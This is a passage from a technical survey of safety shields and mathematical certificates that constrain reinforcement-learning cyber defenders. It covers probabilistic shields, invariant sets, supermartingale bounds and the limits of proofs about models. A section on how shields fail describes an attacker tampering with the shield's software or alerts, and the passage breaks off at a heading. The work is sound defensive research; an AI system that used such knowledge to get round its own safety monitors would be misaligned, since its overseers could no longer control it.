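| Isolate the gateway, web server or workstation | The same | No |
| Isolate the database server | Spread to other machines, but not to the backup server | Yes |
| Isolate the backup server | Spread to other machines, but not to the backup server | Yes |

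The defender learns during training which of the two remaining actions to choose. If the reward depends on serving customers, it will probably learn to isolate the backup server, which customers do not use. But the shield would also let the defender endlessly isolate the database server, restore it and lose it to the attacker, because this cycle never breaks the safety rule.

### Whether a filter costs performance

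Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal filter does not limit how good the learned policy can become, as some researchers had worried. They start from a safety-critical Markov decision process, which adds a set $F$ of failure states to the usual model. The task is to maximise discounted reward while entering $F$ with probability zero. Only the reward is discounted, so a policy cannot gain by failing late. The largest set of states from which the agent can meet the safety requirement, $\Omega^*$, plays the role of $W$.

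A filter $\phi$ takes the current state and the network's proposed action and returns the action that the agent will carry out. Oh and colleagues call it perfect if, for every state $s$ in $\Omega^*$,

- $\phi(s,a)$ is safe for every proposed action $a$, and
- $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ is already safe.

They then treat the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered process, when the defender proposes $a$ in state $s$, the action taken is $\phi(s,a)$, so the next state follows $P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a))$ and the reward is $r(s, \phi(s,a))$.

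Their theorem has three parts. Learning in the filtered process is always safe, by the induction above. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered process, as long as it still explores enough. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered process is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy when the agent runs it through the same filter.

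The third claim follows from the two conditions on the filter. The first condition means that only safe actions come out, and the second means that every safe action can come out. Searching over all proposals is therefore the same as searching over all safe actions:

$$\max_{a \in A} \big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big] = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big].$$

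The two problems have the same optimal values, so filtering costs no asymptotic performance, meaning performance in the limit of successful training.

The learned policy is optimal only among policies that are certain never to fail, and a riskier policy might earn more. The theorem assumes that the system's rules stay the same. An attacker who adapts during training breaks this assumption, so the claims about convergence and optimality no longer apply. The safety claim still holds if the model includes all the attacker's moves. The theorem shows only that a filter does not prevent a deep network from converging, not that the network will converge.

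The filtered process credits the reward to the action the network proposes, contrary to the advice of Könighofer and colleagues. The theorem shows that this does not change the best achievable result. But because proposing unsafe actions has no bad consequences, the network may never learn to avoid them, so removing the filter after training is dangerous.

Oh and colleagues tested filters on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems. In one, a small car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle without crossing a wall. The car's observations contain 40 or 72 numbers, depending on the task, but exact methods for finding $\Omega^*$ fail beyond about six, so they trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe and built two approximate filters from it. One uses a neural network's estimate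 of whether the car is safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and permits the action only if the car slows almost to a stop without a violation, because a stopped car stays safe.

The simulation filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task, or about 1.25 million steps in total. The neural estimate allowed some, but fewer than either an unfiltered learner whose episodes ended at the first violation or a learner with a budget for expected cost. Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the final rewards of these two comparison methods.

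The argument about stopping is better evidence of lasting safety than the count of zero, which leaves out the 2 million steps used to train the fallback policy. The test conditions also favoured the filter, because it could check actions in a simulator of the same car and course.

A network defender cannot stop in this sense, because an intruder keeps moving when the defender does nothing. But the defender may have a fallback that works forever, such as isolating the backup server and repairing destroyed machines. A shield can then permit any action after which the fallback still works, without computing the whole winning region. That helps with the 20-machine network, which has far more states than the billions that Könighofer and colleagues report for the largest shields. However, checking that the fallback still works must cover every possible attacker reply, so a single simulated run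 is not enough.

### Keeping account of risk

If the chance of a violation can't be zero, the shield has to limit it. Könighofer and colleagues describe a common rule. The shield permits an action if the probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps is at most $\varepsilon$, assuming the defender acts as safely as possible after taking it. They use a limited horizon because even very rare events become certain over unlimited time.

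They also point out that this rule can let the total risk exceed the limit. Suppose action B causes a violation with probability 10%, action A never does, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield permits B at the first step because the defender could choose A from then on, and it permits B at every later step for the same reason. A defender that picks B all four times causes a violation with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. If it keeps picking B indefinitely, a violation is certain.

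Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by giving the defender an allowance of risk. The allowance $q$ starts at $p$, the total risk that the owner accepts. Let $\beta(s)$ be an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of ever having a violation from state $s$, with $\beta = 1$ in forbidden states. Whenever the defender takes an action $a$, it also assigns an allowance $\alpha(s')$ to each possible next state, subject to

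$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

The first condition stops the defender from exceeding its remaining allowance, and the second ensures that it can always continue within that allowance. In the example with actions A and B, choosing B once uses up the 10%, and the shield then permits only A. The defender can also randomise between actions, in which case the first condition applies to the average.

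A second induction gives the guarantee. Let $R_n(s,q)$ be the probability of a violation within $n$ steps from state $s$ with allowance $q$. For $n = 0$, this is at most $q$, because it is zero in safe states and $q = 1$ in forbidden ones. If the bound holds for $n$ steps, then

$$R_{n+1}(s,q) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R_n(s',\alpha(s')) \le \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q.$$

So the bound holds for every $n$, and the probability of ever having a violation, without discounting, is at most $p$. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that meet the bound.

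The method assumes a finite system in which the designer knows the probability of every transition that affects safety. An attacker who chooses freely has no such probabilities, but the designer can cover this case by computing $\beta$ for the worst attacker and requiring $\alpha(s') \le q$ after every possible attacker move. The same induction then applies. If $\beta$ at the starting state exceeds $p$, this shield cannot be built. For the patrol robot of Ehlers and colleagues, the true minimum is 1 in every state, so no such shield exists for any $p$ below 1.

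Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in six small environments with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded learners stayed within the limits throughout training and testing. The largest environment was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, a 1% limit and more than 100,000 states in the safety model. The researchers kept this model small by leaving out the coins, which affect the reward but not the danger. In two environments, the agent learned much more slowly with the shield than without it, because the direct route was too risky and it had to find another. No episode lasted more than 1,000 steps, so only the proof supports the all-time bound.

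### Learning the risk instead of modelling it

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents ProSh, a method that does not need a model. ProSh trains a cost critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. The agent has a budget for this cost. If its planned behaviour would exceed the budget, the shield shifts some probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost. For example, suppose the plan has an expected cost of 12, the safest action has a cost of 4, and the budget is 10. Ignoring discounting, the shield picks the safest action with probability 1/4, which lowers the expected cost to 10.

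The resulting bound concerns a discounted sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $x_0$ is the initial budget, $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs and $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The initial budget must also be large enough to cover the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost.

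With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, as much as the cost limit in four of the six Safety Gymnasium tasks used to test ProSh. Test runs cannot establish $\Delta$ in a large system, because the largest error may be in a state the runs never reached, and an attacker has every reason to look for such states. The proof that the shield preserves the best achievable reward is also limited to deterministic environments.

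In the tests, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout on two tasks and after a short initial period on two more. On the last two, it stayed below the limit of 5, but the margin was smaller than the variation between runs. *PROSH* describes the first four results as "absolute safety", but this only means that the average cost stayed within the limit. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 10 allows an average of ten unsafe steps per episode.

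### Acting only while recovery is possible

A third approach learns a model of the system but relies on a backup controller that the designer already trusts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that the designer has a simple backup controller and a set of states that it never leaves, whatever the disturbances. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, learns how the system moves.

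Before each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the network's action once and then used the backup controller for $N$ steps. It permits the action if, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_t$, the system would stay safe and get back to the controller's set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. Adding up the tolerances gives

$$\Pr(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T} \varepsilon_t.$$

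This holds only if the learned model's error estimates are correct, and Goodall and Belardinelli assume they are with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also assume that the system responds smoothly, that disturbances have known limits, and that the predicted states are close to normally distributed.

With a constant tolerance, the bound covers one episode. For a simulated hopping robot, a tolerance of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps gives a 90% guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the bound can cover all time if the tolerances shrink fast enough, for example with $\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$. But if $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the defender decides every five seconds, the tolerance after a year is about $2.5 \times 10^{-17}$, so the shield has to rely on the normal distribution more than eight standard deviations from the mean. No realistic amount of data could confirm that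 the distribution is accurate that far from the mean.

The stated calculation also seems too optimistic. The shield surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid sized using the normal distribution for a single variable. If the state has four coordinates and the tolerance is 0.01%, the ellipsoid misses the true state about 0.8% of the time. A state outside the ellipsoid may still be safe, but proving the stated bound requires larger ellipsoids.

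By the end of training, the shielded agents had no recorded violations in any of ten simulated control tasks, with five runs each. They had some violations earlier, before the learned models became accurate. In a task where the agent had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed, the shielded agent's average reward was 31. A learner with only an expected-cost constraint earned 171 but stayed safe only 81% of the time. Goodall and Belardinelli also ran their trained networks without the shield and found them unsafe, which confirms that the shield has to stay on after training.

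### Solver checks in cyber defence

*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) describes an early cyber defence system that checked actions against written requirements instead of a full safety game. The simulated network contains devices, such as those in a power grid, and detectors that look for unusual behaviour. The defender decides which detectors to run, how suspicious a device must look to trigger a response, and when to wipe and reinstall a device. The attacker wins by taking over half of the devices.

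Before each action, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver checks whether the defender can carry it out within limits such as a maximum energy use for the detectors and a minimum number of detectors on each device. An SMT solver determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. If they cannot, the learner receives a penalty and proposes another action without carrying out the first. Requirements that depend on how the network responds can only be checked after the action, and a failed check also leads to a penalty.

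In tests with attackers who explored at random, moved stealthily or combined stealth with speed, the trained defender removed the attacker in 99% of cases, but this rate is not guaranteed.

The solver guarantees only that an action meets the requirements it can check in advance. It does not guarantee that a permitted action will exist at the next step, and the induction depends on that. Checks made after an action can improve future choices but come too late to prevent a violation. The design does make it easy to add a requirement without solving a game again, and it would work alongside a shield that checks further ahead.

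### How shields fail

A shield's guarantee depends on its model. If the model has the right transitions but the wrong probabilities, a shield that permits no risk still works, because it depends only on which transitions are possible, but a shield with a risk allowance may exceed its bound. For example, if the model gives an exploit a 1% chance of success when the true chance is 5%, a defender with a 1% allowance may expose itself to the exploit once, at a true risk of 5%. The error causes more violations than the bound allows, but when the bound is small, it can take many runs to notice.

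Even the strict shield can fail if its model omits an attacker action. In the state from the table, suppose the defender isolates the backup server and, on its next turn, the database server. The shield permits the second isolation because three machines remain active and the attacker has no Destroy actions left. If the limit on Destroy actions was wrong, the attacker can destroy the gateway, which leaves two active machines and breaks the rule. A shield for the version without the limit would have blocked the second isolation. The error may go unnoticed until the rule is broken, after a series of actions that the shield classified as safe. The same can happen if the model leaves out the attacker's ability to change the shield's software or the alerts the shield receives.

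The shield can also have a perfect model but the wrong current state. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a vision system that misclassifies an object. In the five-machine network, suppose the attacker has taken the database server without causing an alert. A shield that treats this server as clean may permit the defender to do nothing, which is not one of the two safe actions. The log will show a permitted action followed by a violation, just as it would if the model had omitted an attacker action, so investigators have to reconstruct the true state to determine which error occurred. One remedy is to permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the alerts and that leave at least one such action available at the next step.

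This remedy can leave the defender with no permitted actions. If action A is safe only when the database server is clean, and action B only when it is compromised, neither is safe for a defender that does not know the server's state. The set of permitted actions can also be empty because the system started outside $W$ or an unmodelled event pushed it out. A shield that checks only the next state can also lead the defender into a state with no permitted actions. For example, if the rules allow at most two isolated machines and require the defender to isolate every infected one, a third infection leaves no permitted action. The shield's software can easily detect an empty set, but the designer must decide in advance how it should respond. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed emergency action, such as landing a drone, or the action with the lowest estimated risk, but neither restores the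 guarantee.

Finally, a shield can be so strict that the defender is no longer useful. For the hopping robot, the shield of Goodall and Belardinelli overrode the network at every step. The robot never fell and earned the full reward for staying upright, but the learned policy contributed nothing. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers a package while wind pushes it off course with probability 5%. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps forced the drone to take the long way around a building. Shields that allowed 3% or 5% risk let it fly between the buildings, and the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did with the strict shield or no shield.

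Restrictions that are too strict cause frequent overrides and poor service, even though the safety record looks perfect. An attacker can also exploit them, as with the port scan that takes a website offline. In the state from the table, an attacker can force the defender to isolate one of two important machines just by taking the database server.

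## Proving that a trained network stays safe

A shield has to run for as long as the defender does, because the network may be unsafe on its own. The alternative is to prove that the network's actions are safe without a shield. The proof is done after training, when the weights are fixed and the network's action is a known function of its input, so only the attacker's behavior and chance can still vary.

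In a small finite system, an exhaustive search is enough to prove safety. For the five-machine network, a program can start from the initial position, compute the trained network's action, follow every possible attacker reply, and repeat this from each new position. There are only 150,000 positions, so the search ends. If it never reaches a forbidden position, this particular trained network keeps the system safe forever.

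### Invariant sets

The states found by such a search form a safe invariant set. For a defender with a fixed policy $\pi$, this is a set of safe states that contains every possible starting state and that play never leaves. From any state in the set, the action $\pi$ takes leads to a state in the set, whatever the attacker and chance do, so a violation never occurs. A network can still lose from a state in the winning region, because that region only guarantees that a safe action exists in each state, not that the network takes one.

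A program cannot list the states of a car or a robot, because speeds and angles vary continuously. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, found invariant sets for neural networks that control such systems. Their method starts from the region $X_0$ of possible starting states. At each step, it computes a region $X_{t+1}$ that contains every state the system can reach from $X_t$ in one step. It stops when

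$$X_k \subseteq X_0 \cup X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_{k-1},$$

because the system can't reach anything new after that. If none of these regions touches a forbidden state, their union is a safe invariant set.

The exact regions have complicated shapes, so the method encloses them in polyhedra whose faces point in directions chosen beforehand. For each direction, a solver finds the furthest point the system can reach in one step. Each hidden neuron outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, so the solver uses one extra 0-or-1 variable per neuron to record which case applies. The remaining constraints are linear. Where the physics is not linear, the method uses a table of intervals guaranteed to contain the true values.

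The choice of directions can decide whether the proof succeeds. In one task, a network makes a car accelerate or brake as it follows another car driving at constant speed. Rectangles, which bound each variable separately, were so loose that they included collisions. Octagons, which also bound sums and differences of variables, bounded the gap between the cars tightly enough to exclude collisions. But both cars keep moving along the road, so every step produced new positions and the search never ended. Bacci and colleagues then chose directions that measure the gap and the speeds but not the cars' positions on the road, and the search ended.

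| Task | Variables | Networks proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing | 2 | 11 of 11 | 40 seconds |
| Follow a car, exact readings | 6 | 20 of 22 | 171 seconds |
| Follow a car, readings off by up to 0.05 | 6 | 5 of 22 | 124 seconds |
| Balance a pole, steps of 0.001 seconds | 4 | 4 of 6 | 67 seconds |
| Balance a pole, steps of 0.02 seconds | 4 | 3 of 6 | 174 seconds |

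The networks had two hidden layers, with 32 neurons per layer for the ball and 64 for the other tasks, and each proof had a five-minute limit. The car networks had trained on episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and the proofs show that they stay safe for longer than that.

The third row most closely matches a defender whose sensors an attacker can tamper with. The drop from 20 to 5 does not show a loss of safety, although Bacci and colleagues interpret it as one. The method's regions may include states that the system never reaches, so the result is inconclusive when a region touches a forbidden state. The other 17 networks may therefore be safe or unsafe.

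### A bound when chance plays a part

An invariant set proves that a violation is impossible. If the owner accepts some risk, the proof can use a certificate $B$ instead, a function that gives each state a danger score. It must satisfy three conditions for some number $\lambda > 0$:

- $B(s) \ge 0$ in every state.
- $B(s) \ge \lambda$ in every forbidden state.
- $\mathbb{E}[B(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s] \le B(s)$ in every other state.

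The last condition makes the score a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value, although it may rise on some runs.

To derive the bound, let $\tau$ be the step of the first violation. Let $M_t$ be the score at step $t$, frozen at its value at the first violation once that has happened. The expected value of $M_t$ never rises, so $\mathbb{E}[M_T] \le B(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If there has been a violation by step $T$, then $M_T \ge \lambda$, and otherwise $M_T \ge 0$. Therefore

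$$\lambda \Pr(\tau \le T) \le \mathbb{E}[M_T] \le B(s_0).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $T$, so the bound holds for all time:

$$\Pr(\text{a violation ever occurs}) \le \frac{B(s_0)}{\lambda}.$$

If the expected score may rise by up to $c$ per step, the same argument gives

$$\Pr(\text{a violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{B(s_0) + cT}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose $B(s_0) = 1$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$. With $c = 0$, the risk is at most 0.1% for all time. With $c = 0.001$, the bound is 1.1% after 10,000 steps, or about 14 hours at five seconds a step. After a million steps, or 58 days, it exceeds 100% and is useless.

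To keep the bound below 1% for a year, $c$ must be at most about 0.0000014. Near 1,000, but below it, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart, more than 40 times that amount. A program that checks the inequality in 32-bit arithmetic must therefore allow for rounding errors, or it may certify a defender whose score rises too fast.

To cover an attacker, the inequality has to hold for every attacker action $b$:

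$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s), b)\, B(s') \le B(s).$$

An attacker who picks actions at random gets an average of these sums, which is also at most $B(s)$. Adapting to earlier steps doesn't help either, because the inequality holds at each step whatever happened before. The bound therefore holds even if the attacker has a copy of the network, as long as the model includes every action the attacker can take.

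The certificate can also use information that the defender lacks, because the certificate is used only in the proof. If the defender sees alerts but not the intruder, $B$ can still depend on where the intruder is, and the inequality averages over the alerts the defender might receive. If the network has a memory, the memory's contents become part of the state. The undecidability result of Madani and colleagues concerns whether a good enough policy exists, so it does not rule out a proof for a particular policy.

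### A certificate for a simple intrusion

Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) illustrate certificates with a casino where gamblers in debt keep playing with a coin that is biased against them. The same arithmetic applies to a simple intrusion. Suppose an intruder is $d$ moves away from the customer records. At each step, it gets one move closer with probability 0.4, and the defender pushes it one move back with probability 0.6. The certificate $B(d) = (2/3)^d$ is 1 at the records, so $\lambda = 1$, and its expected next value is

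$$0.4\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{d-1} + 0.6\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{d+1} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{d}.$$

The expected score never changes. If the intruder starts 12 moves away, its chance of ever reaching the records is at most $(2/3)^{12}$, or 0.77%.

This guarantee holds for all time only if the defender can push the intruder back without limit. If the distance is limited, the guarantee covers only a stated period. Suppose the intruder can never be more than 50 moves away. At that distance, the defender can only hold it in place, so the expected score rises by $0.2 \times (2/3)^{50}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, per step. At one step every five seconds, the bound is 0.97% for one year, 2.7% for ten years and 21% for a century. After about 500 years it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing, and the intruder is certain to succeed eventually.

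Abate and Ichtchenko also state a converse, that if the true chance of a violation from the starting state is at most $\delta$, there is a certificate that proves it. The probability of an eventual violation from each state is itself a valid certificate, because it is 1 in forbidden states and equals its own expected next value everywhere else. But computing it exactly means solving the original problem. For the patrol robot that eventually crashes under every policy, this probability is 1 in every cell, so no certificate can give a useful bound for all time.

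### An almost-sure guarantee that failed

Control engineers often use a barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A system without noise that starts in the safe region stays there if the rate of change of $h$ is always at least $-h$. Then $h$ can shrink towards zero, but no faster than $h(0)e^{-t}$, so it never becomes negative.

In 2021, Andrew Clark published a version of this for systems with random noise. His theorem stated that the system would stay safe with probability 1 as long as the average rate of change of $h$ was at least $-h$. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that both the theorem and its proof were wrong.

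A particle that drifts at random shows the problem. It starts at position 1, must stay above 0, and is equally likely to move up or down at each moment. With $h(x) = x$, the average rate of change of $h$ is 0, which is at least $-h$ everywhere in the safe region, so the condition holds. But the particle is certain to fall below 0 eventually. Its average position stays at 1 because the few runs that drift far upwards balance the many that fall.

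Clark and Fan also repaired the theorem by giving a new proof for reciprocal barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the boundary, and deriving a corrected condition for $h$ from it. Whether safety is certain depends on how quickly the push away from the boundary comes to dominate the noise as the system gets close. A motor with limited power may not be able to push hard enough. Anyone who relied on the 2021 theorem could have had a function that passed every check without proving lasting safety. An owner therefore needs an independent check of both the theorem and the certificate, ideally by a program that verifies proofs.

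### Training a certificate

For the simple intrusion, a person can guess the certificate. For harder systems, researchers train a second neural network to represent $B$, in a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner trains $B$ on a sample of states, with a penalty wherever one of the inequalities fails.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a state where an inequality fails.
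3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its sample and trains again. If it proves there is none, the certificate is valid.

In the intrusion example, the learner might first propose $B(d) = (1/2)^d$, which would give a risk of 0.02% from 12 moves away. The verifier would reject this because the expected next value is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$ times the current value. After more training, the learner might propose $(2/3)^d$, which passes. If the loop never ends, the defender may still be safe, because the learner may just have failed to find a certificate.

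Verification is the harder step because it must cover infinitely many states. One method checks a grid of points. Let $G(s)$ be the expected change in $B$ from state $s$, and suppose $G$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. If every state is within distance $r$ of a grid point and $G \le -Kr$ at every grid point, then $G \le 0$ everywhere. With 100 points per variable, this takes 10,000 checks for two variables and 10 billion for five. Other verifiers use SMT solvers, which also slow down as variables are added and may report false counterexamples.

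The grid method requires the score to fall by some margin, but when a defender has to last forever, the score can't fall by a fixed amount in every safe state. The score is never negative, so the system would eventually have to leave the safe states, which is a violation. A proof of lasting safety therefore needs a region where the score does not have to fall, and a separate proof that the system never leaves this region, for example by the method of Bacci and colleagues.

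*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty because its systems have a goal. Its certificate $V$ must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 in the starting region and at least $\beta$ in the unsafe region. Outside the unsafe region and the goal, $V$ must fall on average at every moment. The system then reaches the goal before any violation with probability at least $1 - 1/\beta$, so $\beta = 20$ gives 95%.

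Their main method divides the state space into cells and calculates bounds on $V$ and its average rate of change that hold throughout each cell. The training loss adds up the worst violations these bounds allow, so once the loss is zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate verifier. During training, the method splits cells that fail and merges neighbouring cells that pass easily. The table shows how long the method took to prove a 95% chance of success for given controllers. In the last four systems, the noise grows in proportion to the state.

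| System | Variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 9,227 | 7 minutes |
| Proportional noise | 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| Proportional noise | 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| Proportional noise | 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| Proportional noise | 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

These networks are small. In the largest case, the certificate had hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons. An earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory at three variables. Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together, so that the controller learned behaviour they could certify. One of these controllers, with 64 hidden neurons, takes a simulated tilt-rotor aircraft from near-hover to forward flight. The aircraft model has three variables, and training took about 23 hours.

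For a system with ten variables, Kong and colleagues checked a million random states in 94 seconds instead of dividing the state space into cells. The check shows with 99.9999999% confidence that the inequalities hold everywhere except in a region containing less than 0.02% of the sampling probability. The resulting claim of more than 99.99% success is valid only if the inequalities hold in that region too. The region's size is a poor measure of risk, because the system may pass through it on every run and an attacker can try to steer the system there.

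None of these proofs covers what happens after the system reaches its goal. Neustroev and colleagues' method can also prove that a system stays at its goal, but Kong and colleagues removed that part to make the comparison fair. A network defender needs that part because it has no goal to reach and must stay safe indefinitely.

### Using the value function as the certificate

Reinforcement learning already trains a function of the state, the value function. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that with a suitable reward, this function yields a certificate. Suppose the defender must keep returning to a set $T$ of states, such as those in which every server is running. The reward is 1 in $T$ and 0 elsewhere, and the certificate is

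$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V^\pi(s).$$

As the system gets closer to $T$, discounting reduces the next reward less, so $V^\pi$ rises and $W$ falls. The theorem requires that the policy is certain to return to $T$ each time, taking at most $H$ steps on average from any state. The certificate $W$ then falls by at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$ per step on average outside $T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 1{,}000$, this guaranteed fall is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, while $W$ can be as large as 100. A neural network's errors could easily hide a change this small.

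Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 20 by 20 cells where a third of moves slip sideways. For each of eight requirements, they took one policy that was certain to satisfy it and one that was not. They calculated the values exactly by solving linear equations. The certificates were valid for all eight good policies and invalid for all eight bad ones, and a standard program for checking such models gave the same results. They left neural networks and continuous states to future work.

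The method helps less when the only requirement is to avoid forbidden states. It assumes a known set of states that the system never leaves, which in the experiments was found by listing every reachable state. If that set contains no forbidden state, the system is proven safe without a value function. The value function is more useful for requirements such as restoring service.

### Open-ended duties and unknown probabilities

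Abate and Ichtchenko give certificates for a wider class of duties, including everything linear temporal logic can express. For example, an owner might require that an intruder returns only finitely many times. To prove this, it is enough to find a region $I$ and a set $J$ of intruder-free states inside it that meet two conditions. From any state in $J$, the chance that an intruder ever returns must be at most, say, one half. From any state in $I$, the system must be certain to reach $J$ or leave $I$.

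Each time the system is in $J$, there is then at least an even chance that no intruder ever returns. If the system stays in $I$, the probability that intruders return infinitely often is zero. The probability of meeting the requirement is therefore at least the probability of staying in $I$ forever, which a supermartingale can bound. A company that will always face new intrusions can't meet this requirement, however good its defender is.

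Abate and Ichtchenko prove that if such a requirement holds with probability 1, a certificate showing this always exists. If it holds with a lower probability, certificates can get arbitrarily close to that probability. Their full result covers systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not those with continuous states. They prove that a certificate exists, not that there is a practical way to find one.

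All of these proofs assume known transition probabilities. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) relaxes this assumption by treating an unknown number as part of the state. Suppose an exploit's success probability $u$ is between 1% and 5% and stays fixed during a run. The certificate becomes a function $B(u, s)$, and if the inequalities hold throughout the range, the proof covers every value in it. This would protect an owner who had assumed 1% when the true value was 5%. If the success rate can change from step to step, the designer should instead let the attacker choose it.

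Mallik and Žikelić distinguish two claims: that every strategy meets the requirement, and that some strategy does. In the second case, the strategy may depend on $u$, which a real defender would not know. Their algorithms handle polynomial systems and produce polynomial strategies rather than neural networks. They tested the algorithms on random walks with continuous states.

### Learning the safe set without proving it

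Deep reachability learning tries to scale further by training a network to estimate which states are safe. For pure avoidance, the method of Li and colleagues starts from a margin $c(x)$, which is negative in forbidden states. If the designer scales the margins to lie between $-1$ and 1, the value function satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\big\{c(x),\ \gamma \max_u \min_d V(f(x,u,d))\big\},$$

where $u$ is the controller's action, $d$ is the disturbance and $f$ gives the next state. The disturbance can react to the controller's latest action, which is a cautious assumption.A trained network only approximates this function, so it may mistake a state for safe when the violation is far in the future. Li and colleagues therefore use conservative Q-learning, a training method that pushes value estimates down, so that the network is more likely to mistake a safe state for an unsafe one than the reverse.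 This makes dangerous errors less common, but an attacker may need only one. The learned function is still useful as a first guess. Li and colleagues point out that the exact value function could serve as a control barrier function, so a verifier could take the learned version as a candidate and check the inequalities. Only that check would turn the estimate into a proof.

### Whether proofs about models carry over

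Every proof in this section is about a model, and researchers disagree about how much such proofs can show about real systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for such proofs because no tester can try every situation, so tests cannot give enough assurance when a failure would be catastrophic. They propose that developers of powerful AI systems provide a model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and an auditable proof that the system meets this statement in the model.

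Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it, over short periods. This is a serious objection for a defender that must last indefinitely. The supermartingale bound shows how serious. Suppose that for every state and attacker action, the real and modelled probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most $\delta$. Limiting the certificate's values to at most $\lambda$ leaves it valid, and the expected score in the real system then rises by at most $\delta\lambda$ per step. The bound becomes

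$$\Pr(\text{a violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{B(s_0)}{\lambda} + \delta T.$$

The certificate is therefore still useful if the model has some error, but the error limits how long the guarantee lasts. If the certificate alone gives a 0.1% risk of failure and the owner accepts 1% over a year, $\delta$ can be at most about 1.4 in a billion. As the sample counts for rare events showed, observation cannot confirm so small an error in any practical time, so the owner would need other evidence that the model is accurate, such as how the software was built.

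Supporters of the approach have two good replies. The first is that a model can be cautious without being accurate. If the designer lets the attacker choose every uncertain quantity from a wide range, $\delta$ has to cover only events outside those ranges. However, this makes a certificate harder to find, and if the ranges are very wide, no defence will pass. The second reply, which also answers the doubts of Bates and colleagues, is that simulator tests depend on a model too, and a proof's assumptions are at least explicit.

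Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help write the models and find the proofs, and the British government's Safeguarded AI programme has funded such work, including Abate and Ichtchenko's. The results so far do not settle the dispute, because the proofs by Bacci and colleagues and by Kong and colleagues cover only systems with two to six variables, known equations and no hidden intruder. A proof could soon be credible for a component that people designed and can describe completely, such as the rules that decide which accounts may read the customer records. Dickson's objection still holds for a whole company network, with its staff, suppliers and undiscovered software flaws, because nobody can yet justify a $\delta$ of one in a billion.

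## Testing the defender against attackers who adapt

A tester only has to run the defender, so tests can cover a whole company network that nobody can model well enough for a proof. But the results show only what happened in those runs, which depends on how many there were, how long they lasted and who played the attacker.

### What clean runs show

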